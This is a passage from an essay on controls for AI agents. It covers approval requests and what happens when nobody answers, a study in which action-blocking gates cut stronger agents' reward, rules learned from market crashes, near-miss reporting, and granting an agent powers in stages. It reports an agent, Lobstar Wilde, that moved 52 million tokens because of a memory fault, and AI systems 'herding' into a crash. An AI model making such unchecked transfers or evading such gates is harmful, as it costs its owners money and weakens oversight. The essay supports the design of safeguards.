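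This comparison averages over many cases, so it is a poor guide when a single mistake could ruin the company or kill someone. In those cases, it is better to look for a third option, such as disconnecting the hospital's records system from the internet while doctors inside keep using it.

The harm caused by waiting should also determine what happens if nobody answers an approval request. An email can stay unsent, but an AI asking to call an ambulance should probably go ahead after a few seconds without an answer. Sending an unnecessary ambulance does less harm than failing to send a necessary one, though it can still do harm if another patient needed it.

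Blocking may also hurt performance more as agents improve. Kang and colleagues tested a program that blocks actions it classifies as hard to reverse. On airline tasks, the four weakest of six agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 in average reward, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. This is weak evidence, because only six models were tested and an agent that starts with a high score has more to lose. But a more competent agent proposes more correct actions, so a gate that stops a fixed share of those actions prevents more good work.

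### Where the rules come from

Most rules that block harm today exist because something went wrong earlier. The United States introduced its market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987 (Law360, *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*). Limits on price moves in individual shares followed the "flash crash" of 2010 (Fortune, *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week*, 2020). The circuit breaker helped investors in 2020, although it came too late for people who lost money in 1987.

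A failure helps prevent later ones only to the extent that people are willing to learn from it. In October 2011, ten months before its major loss, Knight left test data in one of its systems after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when trading resumed. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake. The SEC criticised Knight for making changes that would prevent only an exact repetition. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit from 2013 on the total size of an order like the one in 2022, but the equivalent desk in London did not.

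People can also learn before anyone is harmed. Chan and colleagues propose systems for reporting incidents with agents, including events that could have caused harm but didn't. Companies may hesitate to report these for fear of hurting their reputations, so Chan and colleagues point to aviation, where confidential reporting lets the industry learn from near misses. A blocked action is also a near miss, so a company can review the actions its gates blocked to find out which dangers its agents repeatedly encounter.

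Rehearsal has already improved one market rule. When US exchanges prepared in 2019 to test how they would reopen after a 20 per cent fall, they found they had different plans for the next morning. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. Simulation can serve the same purpose for AI agents, though it can show only what its designers thought to include. The Bank of England is using it to study "herding", in which many AI systems sell at once and make a crash worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

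For that reason, it also makes sense to give an agent new powers gradually, starting where mistakes do little harm. The owner of Lobstar Wilde kept the agent away from money and other people for weeks, then in one week gave it a wallet with $50,000, a social media account and access to trading. There was no stage in between when the agent could make real transfers under a small limit. An initial cap of $100 a day would have blocked the transfer of 52 million tokens, and the owner would have discovered the memory fault without losing anything.
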